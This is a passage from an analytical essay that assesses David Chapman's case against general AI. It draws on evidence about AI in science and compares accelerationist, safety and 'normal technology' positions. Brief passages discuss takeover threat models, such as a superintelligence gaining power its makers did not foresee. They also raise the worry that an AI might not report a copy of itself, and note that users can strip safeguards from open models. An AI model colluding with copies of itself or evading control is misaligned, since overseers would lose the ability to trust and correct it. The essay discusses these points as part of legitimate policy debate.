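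Codreanu and colleagues also looked at more than 2,600 specialised AI models and found that these and language models make each other more useful. Scientists mostly use language models for general analysis, programming and writing, and specialised models for predictions and data within a field. This complicates Chapman's preference for narrow systems, because a laboratory that gave up general-purpose models would lose some of the benefit of its narrow ones unless people took over the work of connecting them.

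Anthropic's report *AI for scientific discovery* (Hermle, Jones and Althoff, 2026) classified some 207,000 research sessions and surveyed 528 researchers to study how scientists use the company's own models. The researchers used Claude mostly for data analysis and writing, and much less for generating ideas and collecting data, which they considered the most important tasks. They hardly used it for physical work. In the report's economic scenarios, AI's current abilities would roughly double research output in statistics and computer science. If AI automated every step that isn't physical, output in those fields could rise as much as 15 or 16 times. These figures depend on the assumptions of an economic model and don't measure discovery.

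OpenAI's equivalent study, *Science at the Frontier* (2026), has a similar limitation. Liao, Shan and Chatterji analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use of ChatGPT. Of those who answered a survey, 98 per cent expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. They had all enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so their optimism is unsurprising.

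Direct measurements of discovery are scarce, and one prominent attempt has been discredited. In 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then at MIT, posted a study that many people cited as evidence of large gains from AI in materials research. According to an editor's note on Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025), MIT later said it had "no confidence" in the reliability of the data. The study is therefore not sound evidence for either side of the argument.

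### More papers, but how much more progress?

Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) argue in *Could AI slow science?* that AI could make science worse even if it makes every scientist more productive. They start from what they call the production-progress paradox. The rate of scientific publication grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but progress held steady or slowed by the available measures. They compare AI companies and funders to road planners who add lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth.

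The argument has several parts. Scientists can read only so many papers, so when many new ones appear, they rely on work that is already famous, and unusual ideas are less likely to be noticed. Universities reward publications because they are easy to count, and AI makes them easier to produce. AI also makes it easy to run an analysis without understanding it. Kapoor and Narayanan had already found errors from the misuse of machine learning in more than 600 papers across 30 fields. Finally, accurate predictions can make scientists less inclined to replace a mistaken theory.

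Some of this has happened since. Monthly submissions to the preprint server arXiv roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. On 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), called the limit a stopgap and complained of "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 that month, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) in Times Higher Education. Journal publishing has also become slower and more expensive because people have to check AI-generated papers, according to *AI in scientific publishing* (2026), an article in Science.

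These counts confirm that production has grown, but they don't show what has happened to progress. Twice as many papers might contain twice as many good ones, and a true mathematical result counts as progress even if it is one of too many to keep up with easily.

A better test is whether AI changes what scientists study. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 41 million papers. Scientists who used AI published more and were cited more, but AI-assisted research as a whole covered a range of topics about 5 per cent narrower. Djajadikerta attributes this to AI drawing people to problems with plenty of existing data. However, *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science*, an essay on the study, cautions that the career benefits are associations and may not be effects of AI. The narrowing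 may not be an effect of AI either, since scientists in data-rich fields may have taken up AI first. The reduction is also small, and a field could study a narrower range of questions while making more progress on them.

Kapoor and Narayanan's essay supports Chapman's case about institutions more than his case about AI. If rewards for quantity are holding science back, funders could remove them without waiting for better models. But the essay is mostly about AI like the language models of 2025, which helped scientists write and program. It gives much less reason to doubt a system that solves open problems by itself, as OpenAI's model did a year later. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that AI could help science if people used it on the real bottlenecks, for example to find errors in published work.

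### Evidence that science has slowed

In his audiobook notes, Chapman refers readers to Matt Clancy, who maintains a continually updated review of research on innovation. Clancy's article *Science is getting harder* (2022) collects several imperfect measures of this trend. Before the 1970s, about 90 per cent of the papers behind Nobel prizes in science had appeared within the previous 20 years. By 2015 the share was close to 50 per cent. The prize committees may be working through a backlog, but other measures also suggest that science is getting harder. New papers in large fields are less likely to ever join the most cited. The variety of topics in paper titles stopped growing after rising for most of the twentieth century, and patents increasingly cite older research.

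*December 2022 updates* (Clancy 2022) added a measure of how disruptive papers are. A paper scores as more disruptive when later authors cite it without the work it built on, which suggests that it replaced that work, and as more incremental when they cite both. Park, Leahey and Funk applied the measure to 25 million papers and found a large fall in average disruptiveness in every major field. The number of highly disruptive papers was about the same in 2010 as in 1945, but the number of the most incremental papers rose from a few thousand a year to nearly 200,000.

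So science probably still produces as many breakthroughs as it used to, but it needs far more people and money to do so. Chapman blames obstruction, while Clancy offers another explanation, the "burden of knowledge". Each discovery adds to what scientists must learn before they can contribute, so discoveries of a given size take more time and more people. Better funding rules would not remove that burden. In response to the related idea that scientists have already made the easy discoveries, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that new tools keep opening new fields with easy discoveries of their own.

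Clancy notes that keeping up the pace of improvement in computer chips and crop yields also takes more and more research. Much of that work happens in companies, which don't depend on grant committees or academic promotion the way universities do. This counts against obstruction as the main cause of the slowdown. If research is getting harder in both settings, the rules of academic science can explain only part of it, though perhaps enough to make them worth changing.

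### Can different funding make a radical difference?

The most useful comparison of funding methods comes from American biomedical research. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists who relied on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The Hughes Institute, a private body, funds people for years at a time, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. The NIH had shorter review cycles and expected specific results. The researchers weighted the NIH group to match the Hughes scientists' earlier records, then tracked how each group's output changed.

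Hughes funding raised the number of papers a scientist produced by an estimated 39 per cent, and the number in the most cited 1 per cent by an estimated 96 per cent. The Hughes scientists also produced more flops, as one would expect of people taking more risks. These results support Chapman's idea that scientists do better when funders interfere less, and the near doubling of top papers is larger than the time saving that scientists report from AI.

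This result doesn't show that every scientist could do twice as well. The institute chooses a small elite, perhaps partly for promise that their records don't reveal, and gives them generous funding as well as freedom. Scientists also can't all improve on this measure, because only 1 per cent of papers can be in the top 1 per cent. Clancy reviews a wider range of studies and says the evidence on shielding scientists from the pressure to publish is mixed.

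There is even less evidence for other reforms. Clancy reports that prizes can sometimes draw scientists into a neglected subject. He is also hopeful about focused research organisations, which were still a new idea when he wrote. These are non-profits that build shared tools that neither universities nor companies have much reason to provide. Djajadikerta points to Bell Labs, Xerox PARC and the early Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, small protected groups that produced an extraordinary amount of original work. They are good examples of what Chapman means by scenius, but there was no comparison group. Clancy also cites research suggesting that companies had sound commercial reasons to retreat from laboratories like Bell Labs, which would make them hard to revive.

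The rapid approval of the mRNA vaccines for COVID is probably the clearest case of a radical gain from removing delays. Governments paid in advance, companies started manufacturing before their trials had finished, and regulators reviewed data as they arrived. This did not require superintelligence. But the effort concerned one urgent product that drew on decades of earlier research, and governments could not spend as much on every disease. No reform has yet sped up a whole field of science to a comparable degree.

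## Where the argument stands among accelerationist and safety positions

Most people who write about AI agree with Chapman that faster progress, especially in medicine, would be good. They disagree about whether that progress requires general or autonomous AI, and about what to do with such AI. Accelerationists want to build it quickly, and some safety advocates want nobody to build it. Other writers want to limit its form or uses while keeping most of the benefit.

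### AI as the means of progress

In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) published "Why AI Will Save the World". In a passage that Fudzilla quotes, he predicts that AI will do anything people now do with natural intelligence, but much better, and will make new things possible, "from curing all diseases to achieving interstellar travel". Guzman (2023) reported in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’* that Andreessen wanted people to stop "freaking out" about AI. Ten days later Andreessen and Casado (2023) discussed why the free market should decide AI's future in *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado*.

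Andreessen dismisses the idea that software will "spring to life" and decide to murder everyone, and says that people own and control AI like any other technology. Chapman had already answered the first point by arguing that the risk remains even if machines have no real goals. Ownership would not reassure him either, because he considers unchecked power dangerous whoever uses it. Competition between companies might check that power, but the recommender systems that worry Chapman most came out of a competitive market.

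Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute and calls his outlook techno-humanism, makes a more detailed case in *AI can dramatically expand human agency*. He points out that the world economy grew by less than a hundredth of a per cent a year in the stone age, by a fraction of a per cent in the agricultural age, and by several per cent in the industrial age. If the pattern continues, a fourth age would bring sustained double-digit growth, and in 2025 he considered AI the best candidate to start it. Three ages are very few to extrapolate from, but his argument about research doesn't depend on the pattern.

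Crawford argues that AI can speed up research without being superintelligent, because much invention comes from trying things. Edison's laboratory tested thousands of materials for the light bulb's filament. Selman Waksman's team screened over ten thousand strains of microbes to find streptomycin and other antibiotics, and Carl Bosch's company tested tens of thousands of possible catalysts for making fertiliser. Cheap AI could run huge numbers of simulations and literature reviews, and eventually real experiments in robotic laboratories.

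This conflicts with Chapman's view that proposals to speed up progress by automating experiments appear mistaken. Crawford's argument is stronger for searches like these, where a laboratory is limited by how many samples it can test. His examples are less relevant to research on a disease that takes ten years to develop. They also don't show that anyone needs general AI, since a narrow system that tests catalysts would have been enough for Bosch.

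Crawford's argument also avoids Chapman's objection that humans did not become powerful by becoming innately cleverer, because he is counting on more intelligence rather than better intelligence. He imagines every American with 100 AI assistants, and estimates that the country could have enough computing power for this by about 2037. This assumes that each assistant needs as much computing power as a human brain, based on one estimate of the brain's power, and that the stock of chips keeps doubling every ten months. Whether chips with that much power would do as much work as a person depends on the software.

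He is more cautious about timing. Following Amodei, he accepts that data, the slowness of the physical world and social constraints will limit what AI can do. He expects AI to take decades to transform most of the economy.

The two men differ most over whether people could stay in charge. Chapman's central fear is that AI will make important decisions nobody understands. Crawford, who knows this worry from the paper "Gradual Disempowerment", replies that AI can also help people understand a complicated world. In his view, people would act as managers and eventually as humanity's "board of directors", while different AI systems checked one another's work. He wants those systems to come from different models, since an AI might not report a copy of itself.

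This would work well for errors that a second system can demonstrate, such as a false reference or a software bug. It would work less well for a decision about a country's economic policy, for example, where the board would have to trust one system it doesn't understand to explain another. Crawford himself says that good outcomes are not automatic and that people must design AI for active managers.

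### Stopping superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the opposite view of general AI. They argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and that governments should stop companies from building one. Yudkowsky began with the same hopes as the accelerationists. According to Transformer's *Book Review*, he first tried to build artificial general intelligence because of the progress a superhuman mind could bring, then realised that it could be deadly and very hard to control.

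In the audiobook notes, Chapman grants that the extreme scenarios are possible in principle, but says that "no one has any idea how to prevent them". He therefore writes about moderate catastrophes, for which he thinks he can offer practical measures. That is a sensible way to choose a subject, but it isn't evidence that the extreme scenarios are unlikely. His claim about prevention is also odd given his advice to shut AI down, since never building a superintelligence would prevent a disaster caused by one. The claim is easier to accept if it means that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe once it exists, which Yudkowsky and Soares also believe.

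Chapman is closer to Yudkowsky and Soares in policy than in diagnosis, but the difference in diagnosis still affects what a halt should cover. A ban on superintelligence would leave today's recommender systems running, and Chapman thinks these can do enormous damage without any further technical progress. Ending digital surveillance and securing computers would be far too little if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, because they expect a superintelligence to find ways to gain power that its makers have not thought of.

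Yudkowsky and Soares tried in a 2025 book to give the clear explanation of the danger that Chapman had found missing. Collier, who knew the debate well, argues in *More Was Possible* that the book is more accessible than their earlier writing but less coherent, with examples that don't quite make sense and premises that they don't fully explain. If Collier is right, that is a reason to ask for a better explanation, but only weak evidence that the danger is unreal.

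Warnings about the power of AI can also backfire. Transformer describes Yudkowsky's as "intoxicating" as well as alarming. Chapman wants to give AI a bad public image, and this suggests that the kind of bad image matters. People who hear that AI is unreliable and harms them have little reason to want it, but people who hear that it could rule the world may want to build it first.

### Powerful tools without general intelligence

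The physicist Anthony Aguirre comes closest to Chapman's position. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Keep The Future Human (2025), he proposes an alternative based on sorting AI by autonomy, generality and capability. A program that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, a small language model is only general, and the Go program AlphaGo is highly capable but narrow. Aguirre considers systems like these the least problematic. He wants major efforts to manage any system that combines two of the properties, and would forbid artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as all three together at full strength. He adds that a tool may still be dangerous, but in the way a chainsaw is, not a pet tiger.

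His view of science is very like Chapman's. Physics already has physicists, so he would give them better tools instead of building an artificial one. He admits that doing without AGI would delay cures, which he calls "a real cost". But he argues that waiting is better than rushing, because people can build AGI later, once they can guarantee its safety, and almost everyone will still benefit. "Almost everyone" is too generous, because about 60 million people die each year, and those whom earlier AGI would have saved get nothing from its later arrival. He should count those deaths, though waiting is still better if the risk of catastrophe is large.

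Aguirre is more permissive than Chapman about neural networks. Chapman (2023) wants people to deprecate, avoid, regulate and replace the technologies behind current AI. Aguirre would allow some components that nobody fully understands, inside a larger system that people can monitor. For a system that acts by itself, he asks for a guarantee, meaning a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it. He hopes developers can eventually prove mathematically, for example, that a person can always switch a system off. He thinks this may take quite different kinds of AI, so he and Chapman might reject many of the same autonomous systems.

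Aguirre is also more permissive about generality, accepting general systems up to roughly human level. This lets scientists keep the language models many now use, but it makes the limit harder to maintain. The agents on sale by late 2026 had all three of his properties to some degree. He calls tools "probably manageable" while they stay comparable to the most advanced systems of his time, but general-purpose models have since solved open problems in mathematics.

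Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, went further in 2019 with a model he called comprehensive AI services. He expected AI to develop as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded job for people. Some of these services would develop new ones. Together they could become superintelligent without any single agent pursuing its own goals. Agents would be one kind of product among many, and progress would not depend on them.

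Drexler's model would fill a gap in Chapman's proposal, because narrow tools have to be connected before they can speed up a whole research project, and in Drexler's model other services could connect them. But the collection would then have the general capability that a narrow-only policy was meant to avoid. Chapman's power test would apply to whoever controlled the collection, however modest each service was. Drexler also doesn't ask developers to give up neural networks. His model is mainly a forecast of how AI could develop, so it contains no rule that a government could enforce if a company prefers to build one powerful agent.

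### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor share Chapman's interest in institutions but reject drastic restriction. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that people can stay in control of AI without "drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs". They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that should not be treated like a separate species. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word does not imply that AI is unimportant. One small documented link with Chapman is that the notes to his audiobook refer listeners to an earlier article by Kapoor and Narayanan on AI tools that claim to predict risk.

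Narayanan and Kapoor are wary of treating test scores as economic progress. Crawford mentions that GPT-4 passed the bar exam as a sign of how fast AI is improving. Narayanan and Kapoor reply to this kind of evidence that the exam overemphasises subject knowledge, which language models are good at, and reveals little about whether a model can practise law. Both can be right, because the scores show real improvement in the model, but a law firm would still have to find out which of its work the model can do.

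In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation called STABL and placed their position on a chart. The chart's axes are how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects. Kapoor and colleagues put many AI chief executives among those who take only the potential seriously, and observe that some of the industry's fiercest critics share this view and rely mainly on slowing AI down. They want to take both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously, while defenders of the status quo take only the bottlenecks seriously.

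In their medical example, an enthusiast says that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and a sceptic replies that clinical trials will still take years. They agree with the sceptic about the bottleneck but think the sceptic should also ask how to make trials faster, perhaps by doing some of the testing on computers. Chapman asks a similar question about research institutions.

Chapman doesn't fit neatly on their chart, however. He doubts that AI will transform science but thinks it could wreck a society. The chart's axis for AI's potential combines benefit and harm, though someone can reasonably expect much more of one than of the other.

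Kapoor and colleagues also report their first tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. This early result suggests that human judgement still limits such work, and the team plans to repeat the tests with newer models. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so their plans centre on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm. Chapman's call for secure computers would suit those plans well, but not his call to shut AI down.

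The table compares the positions on the three questions.

| Position | Is much faster progress desirable? | Does it need general or autonomous AI? | What should people do about such AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | Yes | Probably not | Shut it down and build narrow tools |
| Andreessen | Yes | AI is the main means | Leave its future to the market |
| Crawford | Yes | Broadly capable AI, though not superintelligence | Build it, with people as managers |
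| Yudkowsky and Soares | Yes, if people survive it | Superintelligence could bring it, but would kill everyone | Stop anyone from building superintelligence |
| Aguirre | Yes, though safety comes first | Mostly not | Forbid AGI and manage powerful tools |
| Drexler | He expects it | General capability, but from many services | Develop bounded services |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Yes | AI helps, but institutions set the pace | Reform institutions and build resilience |

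### Readers' responses

When someone posted the book's introduction on LessWrong, a forum with a long history of debate about AI risk, a handful of readers replied. One agreed with Chapman that the story of an AI that rapidly improves itself and kills everyone with microscopic machines needs several doubtful leaps. The best substitute they knew of was a synthetic virus, which could cause mass suffering but seemed unlikely to kill everyone. They liked the idea of treating AI-generated content as a consumer hazard, like a carcinogen, because consumer protection has often worked and people can help with it without specialist training. But they thought Chapman was too quick to dismiss theoretical work on alignment, the attempt to make AI do what people intend.

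A second reader found the chapter on the Scary kind of AI a useful alternative way to think about the risks. They were not "fully sold" on Chapman's main scenario, in which recommender systems cause social collapse, but took it much more seriously after reading the book.

One of the other readers who objected denied Chapman's claim that nobody has found a scenario with a good outcome, and argued that predictions of catastrophe have a poor record. But epidemiologists had correctly warned of a pandemic long before COVID. Another reader doubted that moderate disasters are more likely than very good or very bad outcomes. A third observed that the public already fails to understand many government decisions. This is a fair challenge to Chapman's central example, though at present someone in the government can usually explain the decision.

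A reader on MetaFilter wrote that Chapman "wildly underestimates how adaptable humans are" and relies on an "overly-online" view of how they behave. To answer this, Chapman would need evidence about how recommender systems affect whole societies.

### Competition and enforcement

The main practical objection to Chapman's proposal is that narrow and general AI may not stay separate. A company can sell a general system to a larger market than a tool built for one job. Scientists get more out of specialised models when they also have general ones. Governments want autonomous systems for military use. In the notes to his chapter on agents, Chapman links to a 2021 report by a US national commission that recommended spending $32 billion a year on AI research, which he describes as a way to make weapon systems much more autonomous. If one company or country limits itself to narrow tools, its rivals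 may get ahead.

A LessWrong reader discussing the book argued that it is rational for each party to race even if everyone would be better off stopping. Another asked how it could be rational to race towards something very likely to kill you.

An example with invented numbers shows how both can be right. Two governments must each decide whether to build general AI. Each would lose 100 in a catastrophe, lose 10 by falling behind and gain 10 by getting ahead. The chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if one builds and 25 per cent if both do. If its rival builds, a government expects to lose 30 by staying out (20 from the risk and 10 from falling behind) but only 25 by building too. If its rival does not build, it loses nothing by staying out and expects to lose 10 overall by building. So each prefers to stay out if it is sure that the other will.

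If the governments believe that the risks are only 5 and 6 per cent, each does better by building, regardless of what the other does. Both therefore build, although both would be better off if neither did. An agreement therefore needs inspection in either case, and in this second case it also needs penalties.

Aguirre replies to the objection by trying to convince governments that they are in the first situation. He argues that uncontrolled AI would absorb power from the country that built it, so a race between the United States and China would only decide "which nation superintelligence gets first". This is persuasive if governments agree that they could not control superintelligence, but less so for general systems just below that level, which a government may well be able to control and which would give it real advantages.

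As well as persuasion, Aguirre's Keep The Future Human proposes a large American programme for secure and trustworthy AI, modelled on Apollo. The programme would build on existing export controls and develop security mechanisms built into chips, so that authorities could manage the computing power behind advanced AI. It would also fund verifiably secure software and AI-assisted scientific research. Aguirre would restrict the public release of powerful models too, because users can usually remove the safeguards from a model they can modify.

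One LessWrong reader suggested something like the nuclear non-proliferation treaties, but worried that someone would invent technology that got round the agreement and that monitoring AI development everywhere was too complex. Chip controls make monitoring easier, but only while advanced AI needs large amounts of specialised hardware.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI arms races may happen, but within particular sectors rather than as a single race, so regulators should deal with them sector by sector. That would work well for medical software, which already has a regulator, but less well for a general-purpose model, which the same company can sell to hospitals, banks and armies.

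Chapman's own proposals address competition less directly, by making harmful AI less rewarding. In Fluidity's *Practical Actions You Can Take Against AI Risks, and, End Digital Surveillance* (2023), he says eliminating databases of personal information is feasible by both technical and political means. He also thinks enforcing engineering norms could make AI considerably safer. According to mypodcastdata's *Explore every episode of the podcast Fluidity*, he believes the advertising industry funds most AI research, perhaps mainly to improve companies' public image, and that bad publicity would remove that motive.

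The last proposal is less convincing now than when Chapman made it, because companies sell general-purpose models directly to people who find them useful and so have a reason to build them even if the public dislikes AI. Replacing neural networks has the usual problem of competition, since a country that gave them up alone would lose useful systems while its rivals kept theirs.

A country benefits from secure computers and smaller databases whatever its rivals do. A hospital whose computers are hard to break into is safer from foreign governments and ordinary criminals as well as from AI. These measures would not stop anyone from building general AI, but a government could adopt them without waiting for a treaty.
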